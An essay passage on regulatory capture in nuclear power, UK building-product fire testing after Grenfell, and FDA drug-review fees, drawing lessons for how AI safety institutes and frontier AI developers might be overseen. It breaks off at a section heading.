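Critics say that the NRC, which inherited staff from the AEC, also kept some of its habits. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident. It found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, and that the agency was so busy licensing plants that it neglected wider safety problems.

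In 2001, NRC staff suspected that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracks in its reactor lid, and they drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for a planned refuelling stop, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense, but the NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, this was close to regulatory capture at an agency that had no duty to promote nuclear power.

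The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) argues that the NRC has to maintain the same commitment to safety among its own staff that it demands of plant workers. A regulator separate from the promoter can still have managers who discourage staff from reporting bad news.

In 2024, Congress moved the NRC slightly back toward the AEC's dual role by requiring it to say in its mission statement that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. This duty is much weaker than the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power, and a regulator should probably consider the harm caused by delay. But licence applicants can now cite the NRC's own mission when they object to difficult questions.

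### Japan before Fukushima

Japan kept its regulator and promoter together for much longer. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. The British AI institute similarly used to belong to a department that promoted AI. A second Japanese body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote guidelines. It too had started inside an agency that promoted the industry.

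On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, then set up the first independent commission of inquiry in its history. The commission's ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers and a local resident, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. They could demand documents, and they interviewed more than 1,000 people.

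The inquiry reported in July 2012 that the accident "was the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", as quoted in DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012). Its chairman, the doctor Kiyoshi Kurokawa, later set out the evidence with a co-author. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018), in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, describe several ways in which NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission gave way:

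- NISA let operators decide for themselves whether to prepare for severe accidents.
- Nobody created a legal duty to bring old plants up to new standards, so Japan's older reactors fell behind as international standards rose.
- The safety commission's guidelines ignored the possibility of a long power cut at a plant, and TEPCO's emergency manual had no instructions for one.
- TEPCO opposed new requirements through the electricity companies' federation, because it feared that they would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

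The best-documented episode concerns earthquakes. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guide to earthquake-resistant design, and NISA and METI told operators to check their plants against it. TEPCO's interim reports in 2009 showed that four reactors at Fukushima had very limited protection. TEPCO then privately moved the deadline for its final report from June 2009 to January 2016. NISA knew the plant needed strengthening but tacitly accepted the delay. When the earthquake struck in March 2011, TEPCO had not strengthened Units 1 to 3.

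That is strong evidence of a lenient regulator, but it may not explain the meltdowns. The inquiry thought, on indirect evidence, that the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. TEPCO blamed the tsunami. The failure to plan for a long power cut matters in either case, because the loss of power set off the events that led to the disaster.

NISA's errors also look worse than incompetence. Its officials knew what work was unfinished, and the inquiry concluded that the regulators had either deliberately postponed safety measures or put their own organisations' interests first, according to Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012). Kurokawa and Ninomiya partly blame a Japanese reluctance to dissent. That explanation is hard to test, and the AEC had buried unwelcome findings in the United States, where the culture is very different.

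### Japan's regulator since 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It belongs to the environment ministry, and the prime minister appoints its five members with the Diet's consent. Officials who join its staff from a ministry that promotes nuclear power are not supposed to return to that ministry, which gives them less reason to please their old employer. Since July 2013 operators have had to bring old reactors up to new standards.

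Kurokawa and Ninomiya called these changes cosmetic. They complained that by 2018 the Diet had done little to monitor the new authority. They also cited a 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose leader said that inspectors in Japan should be free to go anywhere in any plant at any time. Kurokawa was not a neutral observer, since he was judging how politicians had treated his own recommendations, but the problem with inspections was real.

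The authority's later record is better than he expected. It refused to extend a deadline for anti-terrorism work, and in 2020 a reactor at Sendai had to stop because its owner had missed that deadline. NISA had let TEPCO miss a similar deadline. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two years. In 2024 it rejected an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

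However, METI, the ministry that promotes nuclear power, has regained control of an important decision without any change in who employs the regulators. In 2023 the authority's members voted four to one to accept a plan that moved the limit on a reactor's working life out of the safety law and let METI decide on extensions. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change did nothing for safety. The authority still has to judge whether an ageing reactor is safe to run, so the change does not restore the arrangement that existed under NISA.

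### Why American operators let rivals inspect them

The strongest case for letting an industry inspect itself also comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

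INPO works roughly like this:

1. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. It includes experienced people on loan from other operators, who know what a badly run control room looks like.
2. The team watches people work, then reports its criticisms to the plant's managers and chief executive.
3. INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grade from the public but shows it to the heads of the other companies.
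4. INPO follows up on the faults, and the operator's insurer takes the assessment into account when it sets premiums.

James Ellis, a retired admiral who once ran INPO, lists confidentiality, numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the things that hold operators to account. Membership is less voluntary than it sounds, because an operator has to belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the operators own.

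Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the best-known account of why nuclear companies tolerated INPO's scrutiny. After Three Mile Island, they realised that the public would not distinguish between good and bad operators, so a serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. A chief executive with a poor grade had to face other executives whose businesses he was endangering. INPO also recruited heavily from the nuclear navy, whose veterans knew reactors well and had learned their standards outside the companies.

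Shame was not always enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an episode from Rees's book in which INPO got an operator's two top executives dismissed by passing damning information to the NRC. It also reports an argument that the industry's self-policing continues only because the threat of more regulation persists.

The companies' shared interest could also discourage disclosure. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence of poor practices at both companies began to come out. Trout writes that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle and that the case ended abruptly.

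In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep its copies of INPO reports confidential, despite a campaign group's request for them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Plant workers probably speak more freely to INPO as a result, but the public has to rely on the NRC's own findings, and a public institute this secretive would not count as independent.

INPO's results are good but hard to separate from the effects of other changes after 1979. Since then, the United States has had no nuclear power accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But the NRC also tightened its rules in those years. Neither the NRC nor INPO caught the hole at Davis-Besse in time.

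### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

Several authors have asked whether AI companies could copy INPO. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary bodies can do useful work on AI safety. Trout calls the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint safety group, a possible "germ" of an AI equivalent but says it has a very long way to go. He wants the law to make developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual like NEIL that would inspect its members. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

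| Condition | American nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | An accident at one plant damaged them all | Plausible, but no disaster has tested it |
| Rivalry | Mostly regional monopolies when they founded INPO | They compete for the same customers and staff |
| Skilled inspectors | Other operators and the nuclear navy | Mostly current or former developers |
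| Insurance | NEIL requires INPO membership | Largely uninsured against catastrophes, according to Trout |
| Regulator in the background | The NRC can close a plant | The EU has one; the United States does not |

Rivalry is the most serious difference between the nuclear and AI industries. A utility in Georgia lost nothing by showing one in Illinois how to prevent an emergency shutdown, whereas an AI developer that explains how it trained a safer model may help a competitor. RAND researchers who compared seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, note that competitive pressure is a reason to doubt self-regulation in AI. Trout points out that antitrust law could also make rivals reluctant to agree on limits.

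Safety was also profitable for nuclear operators. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a plant that follows INPO's advice can save money within the year. AI developers have a similar incentive to stop chatbots from inventing facts, but Trout thinks their incentive to prevent rare catastrophes is much weaker, because customers cannot see the benefit and a rival may release its model first.

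People disagree about whether shared liability would be enough to make AI developers police one another. In a post on AI liability, Aashish Reddy argues that shared liability gave nuclear operators a stake in each other's safety, because American law makes them all contribute after a major accident at any one plant. But Trout points out that Congress added that requirement in 1975, and the operators formed no effective self-regulator until after the Three Mile Island accident. The accident apparently motivated them more than the shared liability did. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), suggests stressing to AI companies the peer pressure, fragile public trust and standing threat of government action that made self-regulation work.

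INPO is now struggling to get new companies to join. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit fully. Many of the start-ups have never built a reactor, so they have no INPO grade that could embarrass them, and INPO's advice has not yet saved them money. If the leading AI developers set up an authority, small developers could be reluctant to join for the same reasons.

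The NRC is cutting back its oversight at the White House's direction. Nieh has justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But that culture may depend partly on the NRC's oversight. If INPO needs a strict regulator behind it, its success is a poor reason to make the regulator less strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists earlier opposed a plan to replace some NRC engineering inspections with plants' own assessments, because the NRC's inspections look for hidden faults that the rest of the programme can miss.

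### When a president can fire the regulator

The cutbacks follow an executive order of 23 May 2025, in which Trump told the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation and to reorganise in consultation with his cost-cutting team. He complained that the NRC had guarded against remote risks and ignored the downsides of having fewer reactors. That is a legitimate policy argument, and a deadline can prevent needless delay. But the White House also aimed to quadruple nuclear power by 2050, so the regulator was again taking orders from a promoter of the industry.

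Three weeks later Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under President Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said he was given no cause, although the law required one. The other commissioners kept their jobs but now knew their terms might not protect them.

The Supreme Court took Trump's side in a similar case a year later. In March 2025 he had fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), including Rebecca Slaughter, telling them only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. It overruled a 1935 decision that independent agencies had relied on for 90 years.

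The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. She and Justice Gorsuch, who was in the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers without protection from dismissal. But supporters of strong regulation have not always wanted that protection. Kemeny's commission thought the NRC was badly run, so it proposed replacing the agency's five members with a single head whom the president could dismiss at any time.

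The Court decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Court counts issuing binding rules and deciding cases as executive power, and the NRC does both. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics already fear the president could use the ruling against the NRC. The ruling probably also weakens the SEC, which supervises FINRA. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from at-will removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which no AI agency could claim.

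A fixed term is now a much weaker safeguard. One NRC term ends each year, so a president who inherited a full commission used to have to wait until his third year to appoint a majority. If the ruling covers the NRC, he can dismiss all five members on his first day. No more than three members can belong to one party, but this doesn't guarantee any opposition, because he can leave the other seats empty. After Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, its two remaining members were both Republicans.

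The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress still has other tools, such as the Senate's power to refuse to confirm replacements. A law can also require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, for a commission to act. These rules can stop a president from pushing a decision through, but they do little against one who wants the agency to do nothing. A president who wanted a regulator to stop punishing companies could fire enough members to leave it unable to act.

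Under the ruling, Congress may have to choose between giving an AI institute enforcement powers and protecting its head from being fired. The Court left room for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", so Congress might still be able to protect the head of a body that only tests models and publishes the results. If that body could also block a release or fine a developer, the president could probably fire its head at will. Nobody has tested this in court. The American center's case is further complicated because it sits inside the Commerce Department, and the justices did not settle who may remove officials below the top of an agency.

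Congress could also protect the center's reports instead of its director. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies must carry out their work. A law requiring the center to publish each assessment by a set date, except for dangerous details, would bind any new director. A president could still appoint someone who ran weaker tests, but could not lawfully order the results withheld.

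## Building products: a state laboratory that came to live on its clients' fees

British manufacturers of cladding and insulation pay for the fire tests on their own products. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the most important of these tests, was privatised in 1997 and then needed the manufacturers' fees to survive. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a BRE employee knowingly helped a manufacturer in 2014 to disguise how its insulation had passed a fire test.

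Manufacturers also chose the test, designed the wall that BRE would burn, supplied the materials and decided who saw the report. BRE got access easily because companies had to deliver a product to get a result, but they chose what to deliver. Staffing and appointments seem to have mattered less.

The government founded the laboratory in 1921, and ministers came to rely on it for advice on building regulations. In 1997 they sold it to a non-profit foundation whose members came from the construction industry. BRE therefore had no shareholders to pay, but it had to cover its costs. It sold tests to manufacturers and advice to the government, sometimes on the same subject.

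On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because of the cladding, aluminium composite panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The insulation behind the panels, mostly a foam board called Celotex RS5000, also contributed. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick published its final report in September 2024.

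### A pass for one wall

Official guidance for England offered two main ways to use insulation on a building more than 18 metres tall. Builders could choose a material that hardly burns, or they could show that the whole wall had passed a large fire test called BS 8414. RS5000 burns, so Celotex needed the test, which works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer designs a complete wall, and a contractor builds it on a tall rig at the laboratory.
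2. Laboratory staff light a fire at the bottom, which imitates a fire breaking out of a window.
3. Sensors measure the temperature at two heights. The wall fails if the upper sensors get hotter than about 600°C, and staff stop the test early if flames go over the top.
4. The laboratory writes a report on the test. If the wall met the criteria, which BRE itself had published, the laboratory also issues a classification report.

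A pass applies only to the exact wall tested, including the type of rivets and the gaps between panels, as Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower’s cladding system were tested* explains. A builder who wants a different panel needs another test, or at least a "desktop study", in which an expert judges from existing results whether a similar wall would pass.

But Celotex sold only the insulation, and it could sell far more if buyers believed that the board itself had passed and would be safe behind any cladding. The test report also went to the manufacturer, which could keep a failure secret.

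### How Celotex got its result

Celotex's main rival, Kingspan, already sold a foam board called K15 for use on tall buildings, based on a single test in 2005. Celotex estimated that it had missed the chance to sell 70,000 square metres of insulation between August 2012 and January 2013 because it had no equivalent. It assigned Jonathan Roper, a recent business graduate with no scientific qualifications, to develop one.

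In November 2013 Roper told his manager that, realistically, nobody should use the product behind most cladding panels, because "in the event of a fire it will burn". In slides for a meeting that month, he put the chance of passing with aluminium composite panels below 50%, even with improved fire barriers. He put it at 80% with a panel that hardly burned, so Celotex chose one.

The first wall still failed its test on 14 February 2014. BRE stopped the test after 26 minutes, when flames went over the top. Philip Clark, who ran the test for BRE, wore a head camera that recorded him saying "for a first attempt it's not bad, actually". He then turned the camera off. Roper said Clark went on to discuss how Celotex might strengthen the wall. Clark denied this, but the inquiry believed Roper.

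For the second test, which the wall passed on 2 May, Celotex used thicker cladding panels and narrower gaps. It also put boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, beside the upper sensors and at the top of the rig. It covered these boards with thinner panels to keep the surface as even as possible. The thinner panels were ruby red, which left conspicuous bands where Celotex had strengthened the wall.

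Clark told the inquiry that he had known about the thicker panels but not about the magnesium oxide, and the inquiry did not believe him. He had signed for the red panels, and the contractor had assembled the wall openly over several days. The wall then stood at BRE for 17 days. Before the contractor took it down, Roper asked Clark to have the area by the upper sensors photographed. On the recording of the test, Clark spoke of "changing two things at the same time". Most of this evidence is circumstantial, but it is persuasive, because a company trying to deceive BRE would be unlikely to mark that area with red panels.

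Clark's report did not mention the boards, and the inquiry concluded that he had left them out on purpose because he knew that mentioning them would hurt sales. Celotex asked him to remove a photograph that showed the boards. BRE left it in, but two colleagues who reviewed the report did not ask about the unexplained white layer. The inquiry found no evidence that either reviewer knew of the manipulation.

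The inquiry found no sign that Clark stood to gain personally. It thought BRE had gradually grown closer to its clients and wanted to help them solve their problems, and that nobody independent was checking for conflicts of interest. This resembles the cultural capture that Kwak described among financial regulators.

### From one wall to every tall building

In August 2014, Celotex gave an existing board a new name, RS5000, and launched it as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height", wording it had copied from Kingspan. Celotex warned in smaller print that the test result covered only the wall described. But it had left the magnesium oxide out of the description, so a builder who followed it carefully could not have reproduced the wall that passed.

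Celotex later tried to show that the omission had done no harm. In April 2018 it paid for a new test of the wall as the original report had described it, and says that the wall met the criteria. If so, the design described in the misleading report was not bound to fail. But the retest does not support the claim that RS5000 was suitable for tall buildings in general. Grenfell Tower had aluminium composite panels, and Celotex had estimated in its own slides that panels of this kind had less than an even chance of passing.

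Several other bodies could have stopped the claim. The first was Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents the council departments that check building work and also issues certificates for products. Four of its peer reviewers approved RS5000 before LABC had received BRE's classification report. LABC then copied the crucial sentence of its certificate from an email by Roper, including a typing error. Six days after the certificate took effect, Celotex sent it to Harley, the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower.

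The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which sells certificates for building products, had made a similar mistake with K15 in 2008, when it used Kingspan's own text about the 2005 test. Kingspan had since changed the way it made the board, and walls containing the new version had failed four tests. Kingspan broke its contract with the BBA by not disclosing this. The BBA also advised anyone planning a building over 18 metres to consult Kingspan, which almost always replied that K15 was suitable. When the BBA proposed to make clear that the test had used a masonry wall, a Kingspan manager told his colleagues to "let the file gather dust".

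Kingspan deceived the BBA, but the National House Building Council (NHBC) knew the main facts about K15. NHBC insures new homes and is the largest private provider of building control, which means checking that buildings meet the regulations. By November 2013 its fire specialist, John Lewis, knew that K15 was combustible and that only one wall containing it had passed. NHBC still accepted it for tall buildings until February 2015, and after that for projects begun before 2014.

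Lewis gave the inquiry two reasons for the delay. Refusing K15 would have caused an uproar in the industry, and it would have been futile because council inspectors would have approved the product on the strength of LABC's certificate. Builders in England could choose between a private inspector and the council, so each inspector could excuse a lenient decision by pointing to the other, even if both doubted the product. Kingspan's lawyers threatened legal action when NHBC finally tightened its policy.

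NHBC was much stricter with Celotex. It suspected that the company had designed an unusually strong wall just to pass the test, and by January 2015 it was refusing RS5000 on tall buildings, although it still did not know about the magnesium oxide. So a body that lived on customers' fees could refuse a product. But in July 2016 it published a list of common wall types that it would accept without further study, and these could use K15 or RS5000. It presented the list at a conference on 7 July, the day a council officer certified that the work on Grenfell Tower was complete.

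### The government's own test

The government learned 16 years before the Grenfell Tower fire how dangerous the tower's type of cladding could be. After a fire in a Scottish tower block killed a man in 1999, a parliamentary committee called for stricter rules on cladding, and the government paid BRE to test several types. In 2001 BRE set fire to a wall clad in aluminium composite panels with a polyethylene core, the type later used on Grenfell. Flames shot far above the rig within minutes, and BRE had to stop the test early.

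The panels had a Class 0 rating, a British grade based on small-scale tests of how a surface burns. Under official guidance, Class 0 was good enough for the outside of a tall building. The test had therefore shown that a wall could meet the guidance and still burn violently. Officials did not publish the result, and they still had not removed Class 0 from the guidance by 2017.

No manufacturer had designed this wall or edited the report. The client was a government department that could have changed the rules, and the test result was clear. An official who receives such a result may have to admit that existing guidance is wrong and that many buildings need expensive repairs. A public client therefore has its own reason to keep results quiet, as the American center's unpublished assessments also suggest.

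Officials missed later chances as well. In June 2015 NHBC asked Brian Martin, the civil servant responsible for the fire guidance, whether cladding panels had to meet the same strict standard as insulation. He declined to give a formal view and said each building control body had to interpret the guidance for itself. NHBC believed the panels did have to meet that standard, but much of the industry disagreed, and a clear answer from the government would have strengthened NHBC's position.

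### What the inquiry said about BRE, and BRE's position

The inquiry blamed the manufacturers most for the false claims, but it also found BRE "complicit" in Celotex's deception. It concluded that the laboratory had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests", as quoted in Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*. It accused the BBA of incompetence and "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers", according to Inside Housing's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed*. It called NHBC's continued acceptance of K15 an abdication of responsibility. It found that the government had known by 2016 that combustible cladding was dangerous and had failed to act.

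BRE disputed the most serious charge, that one of its staff knew about the boards. In 2018, after Celotex had admitted the test report was wrong, BRE said it would not review its testing rules or other results, Inside Housing reported. That was a poor decision, because BRE's reviewers had missed something visible in a photograph and might have missed similar things in other reports.

BRE has a partial defence. It never claimed that RS5000 was suitable for every tall building, and it told Celotex not to circulate an edited version of the classification report. Celotex gave customers a shortened version anyway. But the full report also left out the boards, so BRE's instruction could not have protected anyone from that omission.

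### How far privatisation was the cause

The case against privatisation is that it made BRE dependent on the companies it was supposed to judge. The inquiry thought BRE had given up scientific rigour for the sake of its finances. BRE's duty of confidentiality to clients also kept warnings from people who needed them. When NHBC asked about Kingspan's latest tests in November 2014, BRE would not answer, and NHBC could only work out from other remarks that at least one had failed.

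But the inquiry dated BRE's poor work on external walls from 1991, when the government still owned it. BRE's work for the government after the sale was not always good either. According to GB News, the inquiry heard that BRE's annual reports on real fires had the same summary of findings every year from 2001 to 2015. The government was paying for those reports, so manufacturers' fees cannot explain the repetition, which officials apparently did not notice or did not object to.

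LABC also shows that a public body that sells certificates can become dependent on its customers without being privatised. It represented public authorities, and a council employee did the first assessment of RS5000. But LABC wanted Kingspan's business, and some of its staff felt pressure to register more products.

A French test shows the limits of public ownership even more clearly. In 2004 Arconic had CSTB, a French state body, test its panels, which were later used on Grenfell Tower. The version folded into hanging trays, which the builders used at Grenfell, did far worse than the version fixed with rivets. The inquiry found that Arconic hid the danger from British buyers. In a statement reprinted in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report* (2024), Arconic denies concealing anything and says all its test reports were publicly available.

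| Test | Laboratory | Who paid | What the client did with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with aluminium composite panels, 2001 | BRE, private | Government | Did not publish it or change the guidance |
| Arconic panels, 2004 | CSTB, public | Arconic | Hid the danger, according to the inquiry; Arconic denies this |
| First Celotex wall, February 2014 | BRE, private | Celotex | Kept the failure from buyers |
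| Second Celotex wall, May 2014 | BRE, private | Celotex | Advertised the pass and left out the added boards |

In all four cases the client controlled the result, whoever owned the laboratory. The need for fees probably helps to explain why BRE's staff became so accommodating, although one laboratory's history is weaker evidence about the effect of who pays than an experiment on auditors. Selling BRE made the problem worse, but public ownership would not have solved it if manufacturers had still paid for tests and kept the failures secret. A law requiring every laboratory to publish every test would have revealed both the February failure and the 2001 result.

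BRE's report was false, so publishing it would not have been enough to expose the magnesium oxide. Someone independent also had to compare the wall with the drawings. BRE's own procedures required that comparison, but Clark knew the drawings were out of date and did not ask for new ones.

### The single construction regulator

The inquiry's first recommendation was to create a single regulator for the construction industry, which would oversee building control and construction products, and would test and certify the products itself. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* (2024) described the plan as replacing commercial certification with state certification. The inquiry also wanted each certificate to include all the test results that supported it. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history, a rule that would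 have required Celotex to disclose its first test.

The government accepted the idea of a single regulator but refused to let it test or certify products. It cited possible conflicts of interest, according to NFRC (2026), a roofing contractors' trade association. The concern is reasonable because a regulator that had certified a dangerous product would later have to investigate its own mistake. Britain's debate over whether the AI Security Institute should become a regulator raises a similar question. But the decision on building products leaves testing with laboratories and certifiers that may still need manufacturers' fees, the conflict of interest the inquiry had spent years documenting.

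The UK government's alternative is to supervise the bodies that test and certify construction products more closely. Its white paper on construction products proposed reforms to these bodies and a general safety requirement for every product. The reforms would do most good if they gave the regulator every test result, including failures, and the power to repeat a suspicious test at a laboratory the manufacturer had not chosen.

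The housing ministry, MHCLG, set out its plans for the regulator in its *Single construction regulator prospectus* (December 2025). The ministry received 184 responses and replied to them on 9 July 2026, according to BCLP's *The single construction regulator* (2026). The new body will develop from the Building Safety Regulator, which already controls work on high-rise buildings in England. Creating it requires an Act of Parliament, and NFRC reported that ministers expected to introduce a bill in spring 2027. Tresham (2026), a construction lawyer, does not expect the changes to take effect before 2028, more than ten years after the fire.

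## Three ways of taking industry money: drug fees, pollution audits and the Health Effects Institute

Funding is the most important tie to industry in all three cases. American drug companies pay most of the cost of reviewing their own medicines, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat pay the auditors who measure their pollution, and vehicle makers help pay for research into whether exhaust shortens lives.

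Whoever pays an assessor may influence it by choosing who does the work, by changing or stopping the payments, or by controlling what the assessor publishes. The two American arrangements, drug fees and the Health Effects Institute, each take some of these powers away from the payer. Gujarat's pollution audits left most of them in place until economists ran an experiment there.

### What drug companies get for their fees

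A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA therefore has little trouble getting trial data, because a company that withholds it risks being denied approval. But in the 1980s the agency lacked staff. Its reviews took an average of 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Every month of delay cost the manufacturer sales, and people with AIDS protested that they would die waiting.

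The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge manufacturers and spend the money on reviewers. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in the year to September 2026, and companies also pay annual fees for many medicines already on sale. According to the FDA, industry fees have covered roughly two-thirds of its spending on human drugs in recent years.

Although the FDA and BRE both depend on fees, a single drug company has much less power over the FDA than a single client has over BRE. The company pays when it applies, and the FDA keeps the money even if it rejects the drug. The company also can't take its application to a more lenient agency, as bond issuers could when they wanted a credit rating. Congress sets the rules for calculating the fees, and the FDA may use the fee money only if its taxpayer funding stays above a minimum.

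The industry as a whole has more power, because the law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates deadlines and other goals with the manufacturers' trade associations, then sends the resulting agreement to Congress. If Congress let the law lapse, the FDA would lose most of the money for its reviewers, so it has a strong reason to reach a deal. The agency must publish minutes of the talks and consult patient and consumer groups, but those groups don't provide any money. The current agreement runs until September 2027.

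Critics charged early on that the law made the FDA too dependent on drug companies and created a conflict of interest, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

### Faster decisions

In return for the fees, the FDA promised to decide more quickly. It first aimed to finish a standard review within a year, and in 1997 Congress shortened this to 10 months. The FDA has six months for a "priority" drug, one that might significantly improve on existing treatments. It tries to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. No law forces it to, but repeatedly missing them would make the next negotiation harder for the agency.

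KFF Health News reports that the average review took 19 months by 2001. The average can exceed the deadline because the FDA can meet a deadline by asking for more evidence, and the company then has to apply again.

Faster approval has probably saved lives. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner under the 1992 law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that no more than 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But that comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, and more public funding might also have sped up reviews without the fees.

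### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline may also push a reviewer to approve a drug while doubts remain. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Daniel Carpenter is the political scientist who challenged Stigler's evidence on truck weights. According to Harvard Magazine, his team used approval times for every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004.

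After the law took effect, approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. The drugs in that group also did worse once patients were taking them:

| Later problem | Odds, compared with drugs approved at other times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
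| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs come off the market. On these figures, the true increase in the odds of withdrawal could be anywhere from slight to very large.

A few months later, FDA economists disputed the findings in a letter to the same journal. They had found errors in the data, and the link was no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. They worked for the agency being criticized, but they had the best records of when each review began and ended. Carpenter's team corrected its data and published revised estimates, which it said still supported its conclusion. The original odds are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect, if there is one.

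Later research makes it more likely that the effect is real. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. In 2017 a separate team led by Nicholas Downing studied 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had later safety problems at about 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.1. This estimate is much smaller than those from 2008, and more precise.

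Downing's team also found that drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many later problems as the others, which is a good reason not to blame speed alone. The FDA can probably approve an obviously good drug quickly, while a difficult one takes until the deadline. Difficult drugs might have more safety problems even if nobody rushed, so none of these studies proves that the deadlines caused the harm.

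Another study, led by Cassie Frank in 2014, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Within 16 years of approval, about 27% of the newer drugs had received a black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21% of the older ones. But the FDA may also have become better at spotting problems or quicker to issue warnings.

If the deadlines did cause harm, the fees were not directly responsible, because the FDA could use them to hire the same reviewers without promising to meet deadlines. Carpenter and his co-authors recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. They thought this would keep reviews efficient without the added risk. But the manufacturers were paying for speed and might not have supported the fees without a promise of it.

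An AI safety institute could face a similar choice. Hassabis's plan would give testers up to 30 days with a model before release. If developers paid for the tests, they would want a guarantee that the testers would finish on time, and testers who still had doubts on day 29 would have to decide what to do about the model.

### Reviewers who leave for the industry

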